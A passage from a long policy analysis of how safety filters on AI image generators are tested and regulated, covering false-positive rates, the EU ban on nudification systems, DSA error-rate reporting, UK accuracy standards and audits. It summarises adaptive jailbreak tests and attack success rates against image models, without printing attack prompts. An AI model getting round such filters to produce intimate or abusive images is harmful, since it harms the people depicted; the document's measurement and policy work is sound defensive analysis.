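| 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.9% | 500 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 47% | 5 |

An FPR of 0.01% would be excellent for most filters, but here reviewers would look at 111 harmless private pictures for every abusive one. Matching the 72% precision of OpenAI's classifier would require an FPR of about one in 2.9 million. A service can reach the same precision with a higher FPR if it runs the classifier only on images that another signal has already marked as suspicious, because the base rate among them is higher.

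OpenAI's newer measures for ChatGPT are milder at first. When the system flags an attempt to get abusive material, it shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the police. A wrongly flagged user therefore loses access for a day instead of losing the account, but also loses the conversation record needed to challenge the decision.

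Waiting for a second flag gives innocent users only limited protection, because errors can be related. If they were independent, a 0.01% FPR would wrongly flag both images in only one of every 100 million pairs. But a parent who uploads many photographs of the same child, or a novelist writing about abuse, may trigger the same error repeatedly. Repeated flags are then weak evidence of guilt, and a reviewer who treats them as strong evidence will make the mistake worse.

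### Figures that would not help offenders

The law makes recall hard to measure, but a developer can measure the false-positive rate on harmless pictures, which are legal to keep. Showing that this rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million such images with no wrong flags, which a large service could easily collect. The legal limits therefore don't justify withholding a false-positive rate for ordinary family photographs. Pictures close to the legal line need more care, because a tester who misjudges one may be holding illegal material.

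A developer could also publish the share of flags that reviewers confirmed, and the number of reports and account closures that it later found to be wrong. It could say who held the test images and whether any of them had also been used in training. None of this would help anyone get past a filter. If an authorised tester measured the filter's overall recall and published it with a confidence interval, an offender would learn little beyond the fact that the filter sometimes fails.

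Publishing recall for each type of image is riskier. Tech Policy Press suggests reporting results separately for photographs and AI-generated images, which would help organisations choose a classifier. But if recall were much lower for one type, offenders could learn from the published figures where the classifier was weakest. The developer could instead give those breakdowns in confidence to vetted users and authorised testers, along with the threshold and the types of image the classifier missed.

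## The EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images

The European Union has banned the supply of AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against generating CSAM or intimate pictures of real people who did not consent. Britain's testing scheme, by contrast, lets approved testers examine an image generator but doesn't require its developer to build a working filter. The EU bans are in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the bans have applied since 2 December. According to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*, the European Commission had been looking into complaints since the start of the year, when people were using Grok to undress real people in photographs.

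### What the bans cover

The regulation adds two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) applies to AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's consent. The consent must be explicit, informed and freely given, and it must cover that particular use of AI, so agreeing to pose for a nude photograph does not count as consent to a stranger using AI to make a more explicit version.

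Point (bb) applies to systems that make or alter CSAM, as a 2011 EU directive defines it, except where national law gives a defence for acting with proper authority. Point (bb) doesn't require the child to be identifiable, so it also covers fully synthetic images.

The regulation opens with 47 recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the law. They aren't binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the text. Recital 12 limits point (ba) to realistic depictions of the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. This would exclude a cartoon nude of a politician but include a believable one, even in an absurd setting such as the moon.

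The recital excludes pictures of unidentifiable people and partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. It also excludes virtual try-on and medical applications if they expose no intimate parts or the person has consented. Under paragraph 1b, edits to an existing nude, such as brightening it or replacing its background, fall outside point (ba) if they don't increase the exposure or change the nature of the sexual activity.

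### How a provider breaks the bans

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, from deployers, who use one. Under paragraph 1a, a provider can break either ban by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material, such as an app that digitally undresses people in photographs without their consent.

A provider of a general tool breaches the ban only if the system meets two conditions. First, its design, training, capabilities or features must make the banned output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Second, it must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" that output and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. A model that can generate a nude of a real person therefore does not breach the ban if its safeguards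 meet this standard.

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Adequate safeguards must be in line with state-of-the-art measures and must "demonstrably" either prevent banned output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood "in each specific case". The provider must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them that don't require significant technical modification. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a briefing from an Irish law firm, suggests that a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show adequate safeguards.

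The recital is more lenient than the article, because safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" a risk need not "reliably prevent" it. The meaning of "each specific case" is also unclear. If it means each AI system, an average failure rate could be enough. If it means each kind of request, a provider with a low average could still be in breach because its filter nearly always misses one kind, such as edits of uploaded photographs.

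For open-weight models, whether a provider can rely on a separate filter depends largely on the undefined phrase "significant technical modification". A host can often leave out such a filter with little effort. If that is not a significant modification, the provider can't rely on the filter, and the relevant failure rate is the one for the model alone. If it is significant, the filter counts even though many hosts won't run it. Retraining a model on explicit pictures looks more clearly significant, and the person who offers the retrained version would presumably become its provider. Recital 12 takes open-source release into account only in describing which corrective measures are reasonable.

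Deployers break the bans only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material, so a designer who generates a nude by accident does not. William Fry points out that the AI Act's duties for deployers do not apply to people using AI for purely personal purposes. Using an app at home to make a fake nude of a classmate is therefore mainly a matter for national criminal law, although the app's provider can still be in breach of the Act.

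### The Commission's draft guidelines

On 2 December the Commission published draft guidelines on the bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The draft explains how the bans apply and adds to the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, a Romanian report on the announcement. The Romanian report doesn't mention testing, error rates, independent evaluation or documentation, but the draft may still cover them, since a press announcement would probably omit such details.

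The existing guidelines date from February 2025 and are non-binding, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). Commission guidelines matter a great deal in practice, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means, as The National Law Review's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) explains in connection with the Act's transparency rules.

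Article 5 and the recitals on the bans don't set an error rate, prescribe a test or require an independent evaluation. Only recital 13 mentions testing. Under it, the CSAM ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance where national law provides a defence. Testers in countries without such a defence would still be subject to criminal law.

The word "demonstrably" in recital 12 still makes testing hard to avoid, because a provider that has never measured its safeguards can show little about them. The law firm William Fry advises providers to keep a written assessment of whether banned output is foreseeable and reproducible, evidence of their safeguards and tests, and a process for acting on reports. The bans don't require providers to publish any of this.

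### Published tests and the banned pictures

The tests described earlier mostly measured something other than what point (ba) bans.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Which failures point (ba) would cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sexual-content prompts | sexual pictures that break OpenAI's policy | those showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or explicit acts without consent |
| White Circle, nudity test | explicit female nudity | those showing an identifiable woman who has not consented |
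| Reuters, test of Grok | sexualised pictures of its own reporters | those showing intimate parts or explicit acts, and only without real consent |
| Bouchaud and Semenzin, nine editing models | topless edits of an AI-generated person | none, because the person doesn't exist |

An authority therefore couldn't treat any of these rates as the rate of banned output. Bouchaud and Semenzin's result may be the most useful to it despite the "none" in the last column, because an editing tool that undresses an invented person in a photograph would presumably do the same to a real one.

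A tester could match the ban more closely by copying the Reuters design but asking for full nudity, using adult volunteers who agree to have such pictures made. Because the volunteers really did consent, the pictures would fall outside point (ba). This makes safeguards against intimate pictures of adults much easier to test than safeguards against CSAM.

### A provider with failure rates of 1% and 8%

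Suppose an image-editing service has an unsafe-shown rate of 1% on a fixed set of prompts and an ASR of 8% in an adaptive test. These are close to the figures that OpenAI and White Circle obtained for Images 2.5 Flare. For simplicity, assume that every request in both tests sought a realistic nude of an identifiable person who had not consented to it, so every failure produced banned material.

The 1% failure rate doesn't show whether the output is reproducible. Ten failures from 1,000 prompts could come from ten prompts that always get past the filter, or from a 1% chance of failure on every prompt. The provider could find out by running those ten prompts ten more times each. All 100 reruns would produce a banned picture in the first case, and about one would in the second.

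The regulation doesn't specify a number of attempts, so an authority would have to decide whether "reproducible" means that a request works nearly every time or that a patient user can eventually succeed. Even a 1% chance per request might count, because sending the same request 300 times would give a 95% chance of getting at least one banned picture.

The adaptive result is stronger evidence of a reproducible outcome because a second-stage rate like White Circle's measures how often a known approach keeps working. At 8% per prompt, 36 prompts would give a 95% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Rewording a prompt doesn't modify the system, so the limit on "significant technical modification" wouldn't help the provider.

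Before anyone has tried an attack by specialised software, the provider could plausibly argue that it is not reasonably foreseeable misuse. That argument becomes much weaker once a tester has published the result of such an attack or reported it to the provider, because recital 12 also requires safeguards to take account of known misuse.

Whether the safeguards "reliably prevent" banned pictures depends partly on how often the model would make them without safeguards. If the model would make them 50% of the time, a failure rate of 1% with safeguards means that the safeguards stop 98% of the banned pictures. If it would make them only 2% of the time, the same failure rate means that the safeguards stop half. The rate without safeguards is hard to measure when some of them, such as refusal training, are part of the model, but a provider could at least report the rate with its filters off.

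Letting through one prompt in 12 doesn't sound like reliable prevention. But recital 12 also refers to the state of the art, and White Circle's confirmed second-stage rates for older models were 3.3%, 9.5% and 13.3%. A provider at 8% would do better than two of those three services, but its rate would be more than twice that of the best one. The provider may align with state-of-the-art measures if that means using the same kinds of filter as other companies, but not if it means matching the best results. The recital's reference to measures favours the first reading, but it separately requires that they demonstrably work.

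The provider must also correct misuse, which neither rate measures. Suppose it fixes the bypasses found in the adaptive test within days, and a second adaptive test with new prompts finds a 2% attack success rate. Its legal position would be better than that of a company whose rate stayed at 4% because it ignored reports. The second test needs new prompts because a provider can block the reported prompts word for word without fixing the underlying weakness.

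An authority couldn't tell from the two rates alone whether the service was lawful. The 8% attack success rate would justify asking for the service's failure rate without filters, the results of reruns and the provider's record of repairs. A provider without these would find it hard to argue that its safeguards work "demonstrably". An 8% failure rate on plain requests would be much worse for the provider, because ordinary requests for nudes are foreseeable.

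### What the ban does about lawful pictures

The two points don't penalise a provider for blocking lawful pictures. Recital 12 lists many kinds of nude material that the ban doesn't affect, but providers don't have to make them. According to Recital 14, the bans are a justified limit on freedom of expression because they are "closely tailored" and require only reasonable and adequate measures. An authority that tried to make a company block all nudity might therefore be demanding more than the law allows, but a company that did so voluntarily wouldn't break Article 5.

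The financial incentives all favour stricter filters. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 10 million harmless requests and 1,000 requests for banned pictures a week. With a loose threshold that lets through 1% of the banned requests and blocks 0.3% of the harmless ones, it makes 10 banned pictures and refuses 30,000 harmless requests. With a strict threshold that lets through 0.5% and blocks 3%, it makes 5 banned pictures and refuses 300,000 harmless requests. A company worried about fines would choose the strict threshold, and it wouldn't have to count or disclose the 270,000 additional refusals.

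The stricter threshold may still be right because a fake nude does far more harm than a wrongful refusal, but a company can choose it without comparing the two. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report error rates for their automated moderation.

A photograph of a woman looks the same whether or not she agreed to the edit, so a filter can't determine consent from the image. This makes over-blocking more likely, because the easiest safe policy for a general service is to refuse every intimate picture of an identifiable person. A company that builds a lawful mammogram simulator on such a service could have its requests refused, and the ban would give it no right to complain.

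For a system intended to make intimate images with consent, recital 12 requires appropriate means for reliably collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent. An "I have permission" checkbox would probably not be enough, since the user is often not the person in the image.

### Who enforces the bans

Providers and deployers face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. William Fry notes that for small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, while a nudification site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. Authorities can also have an offending system taken off the EU market, which would probably worry a small site's operator more than the fine.

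National authorities enforce the bans alongside the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models, and systems embedded in very large online platforms or search engines. A national authority will usually supervise a small app that uses somebody else's model. Recital 33 describes powers for the AI Office to request information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. The AI Office could therefore presumably obtain the counts and the judges' error rates that system cards leave out.

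People can complain to an authority or go to court themselves. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission also used the Digital Services Act on 2 December to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps on their services. Many users find these tools through app stores and search engines, so removing the tools there could help even when a provider is hard to trace.

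National enforcement may be weak at first. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reports that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban when the European Parliament approved it in June. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) found that most of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect, and noted that nobody could verify the sites' safeguards.

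### The victims that the definition leaves out

To count as a victim under point (ba), a person must be identifiable, for example by face, name, location or online identifier. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate, told Soares that this sets a significantly higher threshold for protecting victims. The requirement also makes failure rates harder to measure, since a tester has to decide whether each picture shows a particular person as well as whether it shows nudity. A tester might not be able to identify a victim whose face isn't shown, even if her colleagues would recognise her tattoo.

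The definition of intimate parts has drawn similar objections. Silvia Semenzin, one of the two researchers who tested Hugging Face's editing tools, cites AI-generated pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs, which some of the women may experience as a serious violation. Soares also mentions AI pictures of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie. Point (ba) would not cover such pictures if they revealed no intimate parts, even though it is clear who she is.

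Semenzin also objects that victims may have to prove they did not consent, when whoever made or shared the picture should have to prove they did consent. The rule that systems intended to make intimate pictures must collect consent partly meets this objection, but it doesn't help a victim whose picture came from a general tool with weak filters.

### A number or a flexible test

With a legal limit, such as an unsafe-shown rate below 1%, providers would know what they had to achieve, and authorities would find it harder to treat similar companies differently. Companies face fines of up to 7% of turnover but can't check in advance whether they meet the standard, and one authority could take "reliably" to mean one failure in a hundred attempts while another takes it to mean one in a million.

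A numerical limit would work only with a fixed test. OpenAI's published results for Images 2.0 imply an unsafe-shown rate of 0.87% in April and 1.64% in September. The product would have met a 1% limit in April and exceeded it in September, perhaps only because the judge had become stricter. A company that chose its own prompts could also lower its rate by adding prompts that never get unsafe images through.

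Chance would also decide some cases. Suppose the law allowed at most five failures in 500 prompts. A service with a true failure rate of 0.8% would fail that test about one time in five, and one with a true rate of 1.5% would pass about one time in four. Larger tests would make both errors less likely. Companies could tune their filters to any test that stayed the same for long, and a company already below the limit would have less reason to improve.

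The flexible test stays useful for longer because its requirements can change without a new law. As filters improve, the state of the art rises, and safeguards that were adequate in 2026 may stop being adequate. New kinds of attack become known misuse as soon as somebody reports them. The test also lets an authority expect more of a company that controls its service through a website than of one that has released a model for anyone to download.

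AlgorithmWatch (2026), which supported the ban while Parliament was considering it, argued that providers with appropriate safeguards and corrective measures should not be liable for misuse by others or for jailbreaks. The final text comes close to this, since a single successful jailbreak doesn't put a provider in breach. Had the law required zero failures, no service that White Circle tested could have complied.

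These advantages depend on comparable measurements, because nobody can identify the state of the art from failure rates measured with different prompts, judges and numbers of attempts. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that the ban is "not a strict prohibition" and depends on a system's intended purpose and use. The Commission could keep that flexibility and still set a common test method in its guidelines, which it can revise without going back to Parliament.

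## Laws that make companies publish or prove error rates

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation, and it makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit. In the UK, the Online Safety Act lets the regulator Ofcom order a service to use detection software that meets minimum standards of accuracy. Both laws mainly target social networks and only partly cover image generators, but the figures platforms have already published under the EU law show how a duty to report errors can go wrong. The EU also bans AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, but the ban doesn't require providers to publish their test results.

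### Article 15 and its template

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that carry or store other people's content, such as web hosts and social networks, to publish a report at least once a year on how they moderate it. For automated moderation, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", according to the copy of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Micro and small firms are exempt unless they run a very large platform (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Very large platforms must report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

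The EU Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy, so at first companies chose their own indicators. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) gives YouTube's Violative View Rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Google estimates the rate by sampling views and having reviewers judge the videos. It was 0.10–0.12% in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.14–0.15% in the second.

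This is close to an unsafe-shown rate for real use, which OpenAI's system cards don't give for its image generators. But it isn't an error rate for the filter, because it rises when people upload more forbidden videos, even if the filter works as well as before, and it doesn't count harmless videos that YouTube wrongly removes.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a standard reporting template. Very large platforms first used it for the second half of 2025, in reports due by the end of February 2026. Platforms must give accuracy, precision and recall as numbers between 0 and 1, with separate rows for each moderation system, such as a classifier. They may add rows for images, audio, video and text, and must justify their choice of indicators in a comments column.

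The template has no formulas and no row for a false-positive rate. Its instructions also call for precision and recall "for automatically removed content", but recall can't be calculated from removed content alone because it depends on the violations that the system missed. A platform that followed the instruction literally would always report a recall of 100%, and its accuracy would equal its precision.

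The language breakdown excludes purely visual violations, which is reasonable because a photograph has no language. As a result, the most detailed accuracy figures omit the kind of content that image filters handle.

The rules on corrections are better. A platform that revises a published report must mark the changes and explain the reason for them and the new method, and every version must stay public for five years. OpenAI gave no such explanation when the rate implied for Images 2.0 nearly doubled between its April and September system cards.

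### What eight platforms reported

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports that used the template from eight social networks. Most platforms reported near-perfect scores. The three scores also make it possible to work out what share of the tested items were violations, if each platform measured all three on the same items:

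share in violation = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The numerator is the share of all decisions that were wrong. The denominator is the number of wrong decisions (misses plus false alarms) per violation in the test. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for the published scores.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share in violation |
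|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | about 1% or less |
| YouTube | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | about 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | about 74% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | impossible |

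Violations surely don't make up three quarters of the posts on X, so X must have tested its system on a selected set, perhaps posts that people or software had already flagged. Facebook's figures look more like a sample of all posts. If so, Facebook's recall of 0.52 counts violations that nobody had noticed, while X's 0.99 may not, and ranking the two would penalize Facebook for looking harder for its own mistakes.

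Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall can't all come from the same set of items. With a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95, accuracy can't fall below about 0.89, whatever the mix of positive and negative items, and Snapchat reported a lower figure. It may have averaged the scores across countries or classifiers.

YouTube's recall of 0.0015 means that its system caught three violations in every 2,000. Its accuracy was about 98.9%, but a system that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy, because only about 1% of the items were violations. YouTube supplied some values as ranges, so the single figures are approximate. Six months earlier, Google had written that automated systems detect the overwhelming majority of violating content on YouTube. Both statements could be true if the recall covers only videos that software removed with no human involved, but readers cannot tell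 whether it does.

TikTok's scores changed almost as much. For the first half of 2025, before the template applied, TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy, up from 99.12%. For the second half it reported 91.8%. It is much more likely that TikTok changed what it was counting than that its error rate rose tenfold in six months.

### One set of mistakes, two rates

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) published the company's global enforcement precision for the first time, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake. Meta also reported the same mistakes as a share of all content posted, which was less than one in 1,000.

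The second figure, just under 0.1%, would still mean almost 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items posted, and people posted hundreds of billions in the quarter. An image service could make its wrongful refusals look similarly rare by reporting them as a share of all requests. Meta gave both rates together, which is the honest way to do it.

Averages over a long period can hide a short failure. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled false positives very briefly in the fourth quarter of 2025, while the error rate was otherwise steady. OpenAI updates its image filters continuously, so a similar problem could go unnoticed in a one-day test or a half-yearly average.

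Meta also publishes prevalence, its estimate of how much of what people see breaks its rules. For adult nudity on Instagram, prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the fourth quarter. Meta attributes the rise to changes in reviewer training, which altered how reviewers label the samples. Outsiders can't check this explanation, but without it readers would have taken the figures as evidence of more nudity.

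### What researchers make of the figures

Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist at Canva who now works at the Oxford Internet Institute, calls the accuracy data published so far under Article 15 of the Digital Services Act "essentially meaningless". In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, he argues that the Act mostly collects counts of removals and appeals, which can't show whether the removals were right. He says precision and recall are missing. The reporting template does ask for both, but the reports from YouTube and Snapchat suggest that asking for them without defining them achieves little.

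Davy uses an example from Meta to show how little the counts reveal. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Some of the extra removals were therefore probably wrong, but nobody outside Meta can tell how many, because not everyone whose post is removed appeals.

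Appeal results are also hard to turn into an error rate. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. In the first half of 2025, Google reversed about 56% of the appealed YouTube decisions that it either upheld or reversed. Most of these reversals concerned payment restrictions, which Google expects to reverse often. Image generators produce even less appeal data, since users whose prompts are refused usually reword them or give up.

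In March 2026, the European Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that the new reports make it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. It said anyone could now check the reports against its public database, to which platforms submit a record of each decision.

Trujillo and colleagues compared the numbers companies reported with those they submitted to the database. Facebook reported 171.8 million removals and other actions under its own rules, reasonably close to the 183.9 million in the database. YouTube reported 30 million but had submitted 0.17 million, and LinkedIn reported 4 million but had submitted 0.15 million. The researchers conclude that users of the data should be cautious about comparisons, because companies can use the same format and still mean different things by the same word.

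The database has a label for synthetic media, which could have shown how much AI-generated content platforms remove. TikTok never used it, while X used it for nearly all of its roughly 218,000 records. X also reported making almost all of these decisions without automation on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

### Whether Article 15 covers an image generator

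Article 15 concerns the moderation of content that users provide, such as prompts and uploaded photographs. It applies less clearly to images generated by the company's own model, and a company could argue that refusing to generate an image is not moderation.

X is clearly covered as a platform, but only for what people post there. It reported a recall of 98.65% for the second half of 2025, when users began getting Grok to undress people in photographs. That figure measures how well X's systems caught posts, not whether Grok refused requests. Hugging Face stores models and tools that its users upload, so Article 15 should cover how it moderates them, but not the filters inside the tools, or the lack of them.

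Even on a covered platform, the template would reveal little about how accurately fake nudes are detected. Platforms must count their actions in separate categories for non-consensual deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but they don't have to report accuracy for each category. A classifier that handles every kind of nudity can therefore have one precision figure that mixes fake nudes of real people with ordinary pornography.

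### The UK's minimum standards of accuracy

Section 121 of the UK's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom order a service to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual abuse content. Ofcom or someone it appoints must accredit the technology as meeting minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom advises on the standards, and the Secretary of State approves and publishes them. Ofcom can't make such an order until those standards exist.

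From December 2024 to March 2025, Ofcom consulted on two options for its advice. One was an audit of evidence supplied by the technology's developer, and the other added independent performance tests to that audit.

Independent tests are important because developers might submit evidence like OpenAI's figures for its new abuse classifier, which leave out recall. An independent tester would need lawful access to abuse images, which the UK's authorised testing scheme or an existing hotline could provide.

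Accuracy is a misleading measure here because abusive images are so rare that software that flags nothing would be almost 100% accurate. A useful standard would set a minimum recall and a very low maximum false-positive rate.

Accreditation has a clear advantage over Article 15 because the software has to pass before Ofcom can require it, and the developer doesn't choose the standard. However, Ofcom would accredit the software, but its error rates depend on the threshold each service sets. The standards would have to specify that threshold, or someone would have to measure the error rates again after installation.

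The power covers only some image generators. It applies to search services and to services where users can encounter one another's content. Ofcom told companies in November 2024 that this includes generative AI tools whose users can share what they make. A generator that shows each picture only to the person who asked for it would normally not be covered, unless ministers use their newer power to extend online safety duties to AI services.

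### Audits of platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to hire an independent organisation each year to check their compliance with the Act. The audit covers the Act's reporting duties, so published error rates are in scope. Zornetta (2026), in a law review article, describes these audits as one of the Act's most significant innovations, because previously nobody outside a platform could verify what it disclosed.

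The detailed audit rules seem well suited to finding inaccurate figures. In the copy on Eurlexa, evidence includes data from a company's IT systems and the auditor's own tests. A "misstatement" covers errors, misrepresentations and omissions in the data a company reports, intentional or not. An auditor could therefore draw its own sample of removed posts, have people relabel them and recalculate the precision. It could do the same for recall with a sample of posts the platform left up.

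Auditors examine the transparency reports. Google's response to its audit for the year to May 2025 includes an item on Article 42.2, which requires the breakdown by language (Google, 2025). But that audit year ended before the template applied, so the auditors could not have caught the strange recall figure for YouTube.

If a company only has to publish its recall, a figure of 0.0015 passes the audit. To check whether 0.0015 is right, the auditor needs a rule that states how to calculate recall and on what sample. The Act and its template don't set such a rule, so even a good audit can confirm that a company correctly calculated a number nobody can interpret. The platform also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor little reason to insist on a stricter reading.

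Digital Services Act audits also apply to few services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers reports on 21 very large platforms and two search engines. An image generator gets such an audit only if the European Commission has designated the service it belongs to, and the audit covers only the parts that the Act regulates.

### Audits of AI developers

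US states have applied audits to model developers. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits, from 2028, of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. It covers companies such as OpenAI whether or not they run a social network, but it wouldn't cover a small firm that builds an undressing app on someone else's open-weight model.

Whether Illinois auditors would examine image filters depends on which of a developer's commitments they check. Laws about frontier models tend to focus on disasters. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A filter that lets through fake nudes of thousands of people would fall far short of those thresholds. If Illinois auditors use a similar definition, they will not check most of the error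 rates in OpenAI's system cards.

The biological filter for OpenAI's image models would probably be the exception, since a biological weapon could cause deaths on that scale. OpenAI says only that this filter's recall and precision are "comparable" to those of its text systems. An auditor with access to the test pictures could report the actual figures.

California has also considered regulating auditors. AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires. A register would help with conflicts of interest, which are common in a field where firms like White Circle both test AI systems and earn money from AI security. But it wouldn't determine how filters are measured, so an enrolled auditor could still use NudeNet to score DALL·E 3's images and miss 92% of the violations.

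## What a filter report should state and a regulator could require

To recalculate an error rate, an auditor has to know what the company counted. The amount of this information disclosed varies widely among the tests described so far. The first table shows the counting method used in seven of them.

| Test | Denominator | Sample size | Source of prompts | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
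| OpenAI's Images 2.0 card | all pictures, or pictures in breach | 3,112 and 6,944 pictures | OpenAI | reruns in one mode, number per prompt not stated |
| OpenAI's Images 2.5 card | prompts | not stated | OpenAI, fixed set | not stated |
| White Circle's attack test | prompts | up to 4,000 pictures per service | software that adapts | 3 pictures per prompt |
| JailbreakDiffBench, prompt filters | prompts | 5,750 harmful, 10,000 harmless | public sets that people relabelled | 1 |
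| OVERT | prompts | up to 200 per category | AI models, with some human checks | no attacks |
| Reuters' test of Grok | prompts | 55, then 43 | nine reporters | follow-ups in the same conversation |
| AI Forensics' test of editing tools | models | 9 | one direct request | 1 |

The second table covers the judge, the kinds of request, the filter and the role of chance. In the last column, "counts" means a reader has enough numbers to calculate a confidence interval.

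| Test | Judge, and its published errors | Plain forbidden requests | Harmless requests | Filter identified by | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 card | AI model, no error rate | no | no | model name | counts |
| Images 2.5 card | automated labels, no error rate | no | no | model name | significance tests only |
| White Circle | Gemini, then people; precision and recall | no | no | model and filter setting | no intervals |
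| JailbreakDiffBench | people label the prompts | yes, for single filters | yes | filter name | counts |
| OVERT | three AI judges | yes | borderline only | system and some settings | counts |
| Reuters | Reuters staff | yes | no | test dates | counts |
| AI Forensics | its researchers | yes | no | model name | counts |

Of the seven, only OVERT measured both plain forbidden requests and harmless ones on whole systems, but all its harmless prompts were borderline and it included no attacks. The two system cards leave out the most, even though OpenAI is the only tester here that can see its own filters, logs and ordinary traffic.

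### A reporting format built from the gaps

A report should begin with the product, the access route, the filter setting, the filter version and the test dates. A model's name isn't enough, because the same model can give different results through different routes, as DALL·E 3 did through the API and in ChatGPT. Kharlapenko and colleagues state that they tested OpenAI's GPT-Image models at the default moderation level unless marked otherwise. OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 has a publication date but no version number for the filters, which OpenAI updates continuously.

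The report should also name the policy in force and the date the tester finalized its definition of a failure. White Circle revised its criteria during small pilot runs and froze them before the comparisons it published, apart from minor adjustments for some stronger services. OpenAI writes that it recently moved from a "raw taxonomy-matching approach" to judging the real risk of harmful output. If OpenAI made that change between April and September 2026, it could account for some of the rise in the failure rate of Images 2.0. A dated definition would let readers check whether the change fell in that period.

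A report should give the number of failures and attempts behind every rate, because readers can't calculate a confidence interval from a percentage alone. It should also state how many images each prompt produced and give the rate per image and per prompt, so that readers can compare tests with different numbers of attempts.

Testers should report results for plain requests, fixed attacks and adaptive attacks separately, because a service can do well on one and badly on another. For fixed attacks, they should state who wrote the prompts and whether the filter team has seen them. For adaptive attacks, they should state the attacker's budget, including failed attempts made while searching for one that works. They should also report the success rate with the filters off, for hosts that leave them out.

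The report should give the judge's recall and false-positive rate, both measured on pictures that people labelled without knowing which system made them. It should also give how closely the labellers agreed and the number of pictures on which the judge returned no verdict, since those may include the worst failures.

The report should give the false-positive rate on both ordinary and borderline requests. The developer must measure these rates on the same filter version and at the same threshold as the attack results. Otherwise it could publish accurate figures for recall and false positives that came from different settings, with recall measured at a strict threshold and false positives at a loose one.

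### The format filled in for an invented service

Every entry below is made up. "Example Image 4" is an invented service that forbids four kinds of picture.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Example Image 4, public API, default filter setting |
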